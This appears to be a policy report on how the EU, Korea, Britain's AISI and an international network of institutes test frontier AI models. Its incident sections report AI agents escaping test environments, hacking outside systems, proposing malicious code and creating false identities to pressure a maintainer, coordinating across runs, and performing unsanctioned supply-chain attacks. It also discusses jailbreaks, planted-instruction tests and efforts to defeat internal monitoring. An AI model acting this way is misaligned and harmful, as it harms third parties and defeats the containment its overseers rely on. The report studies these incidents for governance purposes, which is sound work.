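A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens:

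6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations is at five times the EU's compute threshold and half of Korea's. The EU presumes that the model carries systemic risk, so the developer has to test it under Article 55 unless the developer can rebut the presumption. Korea's rule for very large models does not cover it, although other parts of the Korean law may apply if a customer uses the model for something "high-impact".

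The gap affects some of the world's most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. A law that relied only on Korea's number would miss them. Kaplan did not give a figure for each model, so his statement doesn't show how many exceed the EU's threshold.

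He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. This is a problem for Schwab and colleagues, who used such estimates and a threshold of 10^26 to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not count as frontier models by that threshold either.

The chairs of the groups that drafted the EU's Code worry about the opposite mistake. Their statement appears in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they warn that within a few years hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations, many of them well behind the frontier. They want the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

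Both complaints arise because compute measures the work that went into training, and developers keep learning to get more ability out of the same amount of work. A fixed threshold is still useful because a company can calculate before training begins whether its model will exceed it, without arguing about benchmarks. But it goes out of date quickly, and a small state that writes one into law may lack the experts to keep revising it. The EU and Korea can also designate a model below their thresholds, but this helps only if officials know enough about the model to do so.

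### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) listed the Commission's future enforcement powers, which include demanding information, accessing models and ordering recalls. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. The Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Act, but enforcement of the model rules began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

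The AI Office enforces these rules itself. This avoids the bottleneck that arose in Ireland under the EU's data protection law, but it means much depends on the staff of one office. The chairs of the Code asked for 100 people in the Office's safety unit and pointed out that Britain's AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, had been better at hiring experts from the frontier developers. The Office also buys in some expertise. According to Schwab and colleagues, it has contracted METR to help assess the risk of losing control of a model.

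On 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of models with systemic risk, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these providers received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October she said the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

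The first hard case for the EU's AI rules came from accidents during testing. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

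Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said publicly that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December it had not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research. Zhang Ying explains the argument in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is a company that puts a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. An unreleased model in a test environment would therefore not count as a general-purpose model, and its developer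 would have no Article 55 duties for it.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives this view some support, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the law it interprets. The Commission would probably have a better case if the escaped model later went on sale, or was a version of one already on sale, because the incident would then be relevant to a product's risk assessment.

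The answer matters beyond these two companies. If the exemption covers internal testing, the EU can set a product standard that requires a test before a model goes on sale, but not a process standard for how the developer contains the model during earlier tests. Developers often switch off safeguards for those earlier tests, so the exemption would cover some of the riskiest moments in a model's development.

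Anton Leicht, a critic whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He thinks middle powers would do better to govern how companies deploy models in their countries. The Commission's requests show that it is willing to use the mildest of its powers. A fine or an order to change a model would be much stronger evidence against Leicht's view.

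The EU is still working out what good testing involves. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent. Its *Call for participants* invited experts to another workshop, on evaluators who work inside a developer. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for countries to collaborate on testing frontier models, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). A small state with good evaluators has a chance to influence the EU's methods before they are settled.

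### Has the Code changed testing worldwide?

There is little public evidence that the Code has led developers to run tests they would not otherwise have run. The clearest sign of the Code's influence is Anthropic's compliance framework, which covers the Code and California's law together. The framework shows that Anthropic has organised its work around both, but not which tests it would have dropped without them.

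Comparing the Code with what companies publish doesn't show whether it changed their testing either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements on elicitation with the published testing of eight American and Chinese developers. It finds some overlap, such as varying how much computing power a model may use in tests of cyber and weapons-related abilities. But the Code calls for methods that are at least state of the art, so the best companies would match it in places even if it had no influence on them. A better study would compare signatories with other developers before and after July 2025.

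In one case, SecureBio had 15 business days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report on the model. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, suggests 20. The shorter period is not necessarily a breach, because the Code's figure is only an example and includes time to design a test, which SecureBio may not have needed. But OpenAI released the model two business days after the report, so the launch date seems more likely than the Code to explain the schedule.

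Companies could have added tests for the EU without the public knowing, because their Model Reports go to the AI Office under confidentiality rules. The AI Office could help by publishing a summary of what signatories changed after signing.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a broader dataset that seems more encouraging for the EU, though it doesn't cover tests of frontier models. In this Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. These are mainly companies that use AI, and many may mention the Act only because it applies to their European business.

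### Can a developer comply in Europe alone?

Schwab and colleagues summarise a disagreement among researchers over whether to expect the Act's effects to spread at all. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can comply with AI rules market by market, which they could not do with data protection law. Companies had to rebuild their data systems to satisfy the EU, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. An AI company can offer the same model everywhere but give European customers full documentation and customers elsewhere the legal minimum. Running both tiers costs little because the company has already paid for the model.

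Iradukunda (2025) takes the opposite view, that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Iradukunda argues that signatories will treat the Code as their global baseline because customising a model for each market would be expensive.

The two are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Rules for these might eventually force changes to the model itself, and the EU could then influence practice elsewhere if it specified the changes early enough. What remains in dispute is how much of the Code works in this way. The measures in its text vary:

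| Measure in the Code | Can a developer limit it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No. The result holds for the model everywhere. |
| Protecting the model's weights from theft | No. A thief could copy the same weights from any data centre. |
| Training the model to refuse requests | Only by maintaining a second model. |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of the model | Yes. |
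| Limiting access to approved users | Yes. |
| Sending a Model Report to the AI Office | Yes. |
| Withholding the model from sale | Yes. |

Iradukunda is right about testing and security, but the claim is weaker for safeguards, because the Code lists refusal training, filters and restricted access as examples and lets the company choose among them. A developer that wants to offer a less restricted product outside Europe can meet its commitments with filters that it applies only to European users, if they work well enough. Christoph's argument holds for that developer even though its model is at the frontier.

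The EU could change this by asking for safeguards inside the model when a test finds a serious danger. That would cost developers more, and some might respond by releasing their best models in Europe late or not at all.

### Few copies and four stalled bills

Other governments have copied the AI Act much less than they copied the EU's data protection law. In an earlier count for CEPA, Bologa found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Peru had two AI laws that resembled the EU's, though analysts doubted it could enforce them. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches.

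Canada has since moved further away. A Canadian expert who spoke to Schwab and colleagues in 2026 did not expect a general AI law. The researchers found nothing in Peru on evaluating general-purpose models. Several governments have borrowed the Act's idea of "high-risk" uses, but none of the other nineteen jurisdictions in the sample has adopted by name its separate category for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most for testing frontier models.

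Bologa gives several reasons. The Act is complicated, and the law professor Ugo Pagallo calls it a patchwork of product-safety checks, rights tests and voluntary codes. The EU also acted before international bodies had agreed on an approach. Finally, the Act makes companies pay for assessments and documentation before they launch a product, which puts off governments that hope to attract those companies.

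The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* offers a different explanation, that the Act covers too little. The paper examines nine ways people could use AI to do harm, and the Act deals extensively with only one, surveillance and oppression by the state. The Act covers four others partly and the remaining four, including biological and chemical weapons, only incidentally or not at all. Other EU laws fill some of the gaps, but a country that copied only the AI Act would not get those laws.

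This criticism is only partly fair to the EU's rules on frontier models, since the Code names biological weapons and cyberattacks. But it points to a difficulty for governments that want to copy those rules, because the Act's text on testing is brief and most of the useful detail is in the voluntary Code that developers signed with the EU. Another country could easily copy Article 55, but it would still need its own code, companies willing to follow it, and an office that could tell whether their tests were any good.

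Four of the twenty jurisdictions have drafted bills that would place binding evaluation duties on developers. None had passed by 30 July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset:

- Brazil's bill dates from 2023. The Senate approved it in late 2024, after which it went to the lower house. Bologa reports that pressure from industry had already weakened some of its rules on high-risk systems.
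- Chile's bill has been before the legislature since 2024 and contains four mandatory evaluation provisions. A Chilean expert described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the AI Act and said that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.
- Kenya's bill, from 2026, would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and have a regulator accredit AI auditors.
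- Nigeria's bill, from 2025, would also introduce accredited auditors and require a minister to report each year on compliance.

If all four passed, the number of middle powers with binding duties of this kind would rise from one to five, and Africa and Latin America would have their first such laws. The new laws might also require four separate sets of tests. Kenya and Nigeria would have more influence over developers if they accepted each other's accredited auditors, since a company could then satisfy both with one audit.

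Two small European states rely on the EU's law. Bologa notes that Norway, which is not an EU member, is incorporating the AI Act into its own legislation. Switzerland has decided not to copy the Act, and experts told Schwab and colleagues that the country has so few AI rules of its own partly because the Act already covers companies outside the EU that sell there. Swiss users may benefit from tests that a developer runs for the EU, but the Swiss government has no right to see the results.

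## Britain's testing institute: influence without legal power

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models with developers' consent, since British law does not require developers to test the models or show them to the government. In late 2024, months before the EU's testing duties took effect, AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

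### How AISI gets access to unreleased models

AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and used public money to hire people who could otherwise have worked for developers. In February 2024 AISI reported that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and hired 23 researchers since October. By May its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers, and it had announced an office in San Francisco. It also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, which it runs with partners. The project has £27 million in total and chose 60 proposals in its first round.

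Shepparton News reports that developers supply their models under voluntary agreements. Some of these agreements also cover joint research. Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with AISI in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with the institute on evaluating dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards.

The developers probably cooperate for several reasons. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, which has knowledge of real attackers that a company cannot easily buy. The public also gives more weight to a government's favourable finding than to a company's own. Some developers may hope that cooperation will make a binding law seem unnecessary.

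AISI gets deeper access to models than customers do. A developer may switch off the classifiers that detect and block misuse of a model so that AISI can measure what the model can do. AISI also attacks safeguards to find their weaknesses, and by September 2025 it had voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on this work. In July 2026 it described its attempts to defeat the systems that frontier developers use to monitor AI inside their companies.

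Foreign rules may not cover such internal processes. AISI can examine them with developers' permission, but it can't require them to grant access. Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, and the American government has asked developers to withhold models from the institute.

AISI can test a model whose weights are public without anyone's permission. In July 2026 it reported that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Any government with enough computing power and skilled staff could make this kind of comparison, which would give it some warning of the capabilities anyone will soon be able to download.

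After a test, AISI gives its findings to the developer and often publishes a version of them. The developer may also describe the work in its system card, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Publication gives AISI some leverage, because a company that ignores a serious warning may have to explain itself later. But AISI's public account can come too late to affect a launch. AISI published its report on hacking by GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

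### Inspect and the spread of methods

AISI also influences testing through software. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free, open-source framework for running evaluations of language models. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts:

- A dataset holds the tasks and, where they exist, the correct answers.
- A solver puts each task to the model, either as one question or as a long session in which the model uses tools.
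- A scorer marks the result, for example by matching text or by asking a second model to grade it.

A team can replace one part and keep the others. For example, an institute in Kenya could write a dataset in Swahili, run it on the models AISI tests, and score it the same way. It would not have to build the software that connects to each developer's models, records what they do and handles errors.

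Common software also makes results easier to compare. The same model can get different scores depending on its tools and how long it may work. When AISI raised the limits on computing power in tests of AI agents, the models' measured ability changed, and so did the apparent pace of progress among the most advanced models. Two governments that use the same questions but different limits could therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Inspect lets them share the settings along with the questions.

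AISI has added to Inspect several times. In November 2024 it published dozens of ready-made evaluations, and in 2025 it released a toolkit for running AI agents in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Inspect Scout helps researchers search the long transcripts that agents produce. In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which makes public parts of the research systems behind its own tests, and presented it to other governments' institutes at a meeting in Seoul the following month. A newer tool, optstop, ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, which should help institutes with small budgets.

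Other groups also build on Inspect. Meridian Labs publishes a version of Petri for use with Inspect. Petri uses language models to simulate the situation around the model under test, and AISI used it to test GPT-6 Astra. The total number of Inspect users is hard to know because anyone can download open-source software without telling its maker.

Inspect mostly affects how to run a test, which is only one of the decisions in an evaluation norm. A developer can use it with easy questions, set its own pass mark and keep the results private. Shared software can also spread mistakes. If the model that grades the answers is poor at judging Swahili, every institute that uses that model will have the same problem.

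### The December 2026 test

AISI tests hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. AISI then built harder ranges.

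The hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI left a weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range has stronger security and no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The work took five months.

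AISI gave three OpenAI models the range to solve without human help, with their cyber safeguards off:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

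Twelve runs is a small sample, but the model succeeded in all of them. If its true success rate on this range were 78%, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing that (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher.

How well the result applies to real companies is much less certain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits AISI acknowledged. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking in separately from moving around inside the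 network.

Other limits may have led the test to understate the model's abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, and AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The comparison between models is also fairly robust, since all three were tested on the same range.

### What OpenAI did with the result

OpenAI rates the cyber ability of its models on its own scale, on which "Critical" is the top level. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results, which bear mainly on the second criterion, support the Critical rating.

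According to Constantin, AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model four days later with the Critical rating. Thesis9 recounts that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. Only approved security users can get the more permissive version, and OpenAI monitors their use.

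The case is clear evidence only of the fourth step of adoption, access for an outsider before release. The order of events would also fit the fifth and last step, a release that changed because of AISI, but OpenAI has not publicly attributed the safeguards to AISI's findings. Before it released the first Astra model, OpenAI had also written that its preliminary evaluations could not rule out the Critical level, so it may have planned the restrictions before AISI ran any tests.

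An earlier test of GPT-6 Astra is less clearly a success for AISI. Before the model's release, AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside its assigned task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, so that the damage spreads to them. This unfavourable result from a government tester did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. The release doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the warning, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that should block such behaviour.

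Attempts to defeat safeguards seem more likely to produce changes, because they give the developer a specific fault to repair. OpenAI partly credits internal and external testing, and the repairs that followed, for GPT-6 Astra's improved resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It also rechecks the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Test results changed the product, which is the fifth step, but OpenAI doesn't separate AISI's contribution from that of its other testers.

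SecureBio's influence on GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to trace, since OpenAI updated the model after SecureBio warned about refusals. SecureBio is a private organisation with no official authority, so a tester evidently doesn't need to be part of a government to change a model. AISI could make its own influence clearer by publishing what it told a developer before each release and what the developer did in response.

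### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 one of AISI's tests affected people outside the institute. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an old one, using 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models access to the open internet so they could download tools. Both choices were common in such tests.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code for a real open-source software project. It had also created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

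AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave on its own, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

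AISI made several mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible to finish within the rules. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open access when models were weaker and did not reconsider soon enough as they improved. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so the alarm came from general network security. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed.

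The model's conduct still needs explaining, because it sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less strongly.

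### Can developers still trust a state tester?

The incident weakened AISI's case for access. A government that asks a company for a model without safeguards is promising to contain it, and AISI failed to do so. A developer reluctant to share its models now has a defensible reason to refuse. The Record reported that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment across the industry.

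But the companies had failed in the same way. OpenAI's agent had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests built by an outside partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet even though its instructions described a simulation without internet access. So developers can hardly claim that dangerous tests are safe just because they run the tests themselves.

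AISI's openness also counts in its favour. It published an account and a technical report on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and the study by Järviniemi and colleagues in October. It notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and planned an independent review by METR. Because AISI sells no models and published a list of its own errors, it is harder to suspect of a publicity stunt. Out-Law noted that some commentators suspected the wider run of incidents was a stunt to advertise how powerful the new models were.

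But AISI gave itself too much credit when it wrote that it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour. It had set out to compare two cyber ranges, and it learned of the attack from a network alarm. A tester with weaker security might have missed it.

AISI now has to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It promised to use monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time, and to check that each task has a legitimate solution. AISI (2026) reported in October that it had done extensive work on security, sandboxing and monitoring. It simulated every action in its later study of GPT-6 Astra's attacks, and it kept Zero Energy off the internet.

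This makes the tests safer but the results easier to dispute. A developer can argue that its model misbehaved only because it detected that nobody involved was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence, since Mythos 5 has also mistaken real people for fictional ones.

OpenAI continued to give AISI its new models after the incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic as looking forward to working with AISI on the investigation, and AISI's tests of Mythos 5.2 appear in the model's system card. AISI kept enough trust to continue its work, though an institute with a shorter record might not have.

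### What a smaller country could copy

The software is the easiest part to copy, because it is free. The cost of running the models need not be a barrier either, since twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at the median price. The expensive parts are the five months of specialist work to build the range and the staff to run it safely. Two models solved the range the first time AISI used it, so an institute also has to keep paying for harder tests.

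A small institute would do better to choose a subject that larger ones neglect, such as safeguards in a local language, and to test open-weight models while it builds a track record. It could then offer developers a finding they don't already have. Partnerships can provide some of what a small institute lacks. In May 2026, AISI agreed with Australia's institute to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research, though such an agreement does not give the junior partner access to an unreleased model.

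Pre-release access is much harder to reproduce. Britain began early, hired well-known researchers, and could draw on a strong cyber agency. A tenth institute asking for the same model in the same few days before launch has less to offer. It would also need a secure place to run the model, and after July 2026 developers have good reason to ask for proof that it is secure.

Canada and Japan also have testing institutes. Schwab and colleagues found that almost no such body in a middle power has the authority to act on its results, so these institutes too need other ways to influence developers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's institute that evaluators be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. A small institute can develop such a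 proposal without access to any unreleased model, and the proposal may influence testers who have that access.

Japan's purchasing rules include AI tests, which gives it leverage that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. A smaller state could also require tests for the systems its hospitals and ministries buy. But its contracts would be worth less to a developer, so it would probably have to ask for a test that the company has already run or that several governments accept.

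## The international network of AI testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) lets small institutes work on testing methods with larger ones. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada's proposal on what evaluators should disclose came out of the Network.

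The Network has no legal powers. It can't require developers to provide their models or make its members use a particular method. It runs joint tests and publishes guidance, and companies and governments are free to ignore both.

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that delegates pledged $11 million for research on protecting against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes. AISI listed the same ten members after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, so the Network had apparently not grown. India, which hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit, is not a member.

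### Dropping "safety" from the name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, changed the group's name and made Britain its coordinator. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement emphasises public trust, adoption and growth, and mentions no specific danger from AI.

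The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Network's new name may also have made it easier for the United States to stay, though this is an inference, since the British announcement gives no such reason. The United States took no part in the Network's joint tests of July 2025, but CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting.

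The Network's work has changed along with its name. Its joint tests had covered crime, privacy, fraud and hacking, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint test after the one in July 2025. In February 2026 the members said it was an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how a capability could lead to real harm. The question is reasonable for tests of ordinary usefulness, but a group of safety institutes would probably have assumed that they should.

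### One model, three sets of scores

The Network began with a pilot. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They knew that two of the benchmarks were too easy to distinguish good models, but they wanted to compare methods. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) gives these scores:

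| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading (SQuAD 2.0), score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in the mathematics results was unintended. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same examples. After sharing their code and records, they traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how the software extracted the final answer from the text. Singapore first measured an error rate of 10.1%, which fell to 3.8% after the correction.

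The gap in reading was deliberate. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and refined its instructions, while the other two gave only basic ones. Both approaches are legitimate. The first measures what the model can do with skilled help, and the second is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were always in English, even when the question was in another language. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

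### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, published for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part, which Singapore led. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

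The full set contained 699 prompts:

- 251 attempts at jailbreaking
- 148 on privacy
- 100 on violations of intellectual property
- 100 on violent crime
- 100 on non-violent crime, such as money laundering

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, although they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot, its own software, and had a third model judge whether each answer was acceptable. Speakers of each language then graded the answers, and the speakers' grades counted where they differed from the model's.

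On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within roughly 10–15% of it. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% and 14%.

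In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them would want to know which model produced which results, but the report does not disclose this.

The automatic grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, it had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One such prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a given address. The model explained what such a test requires and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automatic grader accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human grader rejected it for helping to invade the man's privacy.

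The human verdicts are also imperfect, since most languages had few graders and little cross-checking, and the results come from a single run. In the next exercise, the Network put the automatic verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the graders, which suggests that the true disagreement between human and automatic verdicts may have been higher in this one.

Only someone with local knowledge would catch some of the errors. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to tempt the models into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user would have been legal. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so a grader that looks for a flat "no" could miss the refusals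 they did give.

Britain led a separate test of Mistral Large's hacking ability. The institutes ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each, which *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the Network's summary, reports as 130,000 prompts. The summary gives no scores. Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on their instructions and on Britain's Inspect software before they started, so they did not have to reconcile the results later.

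### Agents in nine languages

In July 2025 the Network tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe this as its largest exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools. The tasks put agents in three kinds of situation:

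- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should ignore it.
- The user's request is innocent but risky, perhaps because two contacts have the same name. The agent should ask which one the user means.

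The two models, which the report does not name, passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These rates are far below those in the earlier test of chat answers, but the models and tasks were different. The pass rate also reflects skill as well as safety, because an agent failed if it lacked the skill to finish a harmless task. This happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

Canada's institute found that the agents resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. The agents also failed to use the tools more often in Farsi, so the institute suspects that they were worse at following instructions in that language. If so, they will become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A regulator who saw only the pass rate would find it reassuring and might not repeat the test on the next model.

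The exercise found no consistent gap between English and other languages. The stronger model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, but with 156 tasks in each language, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 points if the two sets are treated as independent samples. The weaker model did better in French than in English. But *MAPS* (2025), a separate set of agent tests in eleven languages, found that agents became less reliable and more vulnerable outside English, so it is still unclear whether agents generally do worse in other languages.

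When two models graded the agents, one disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The models did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient. A developer that tests in these languages without human graders will therefore tend to overestimate how safe its model is.

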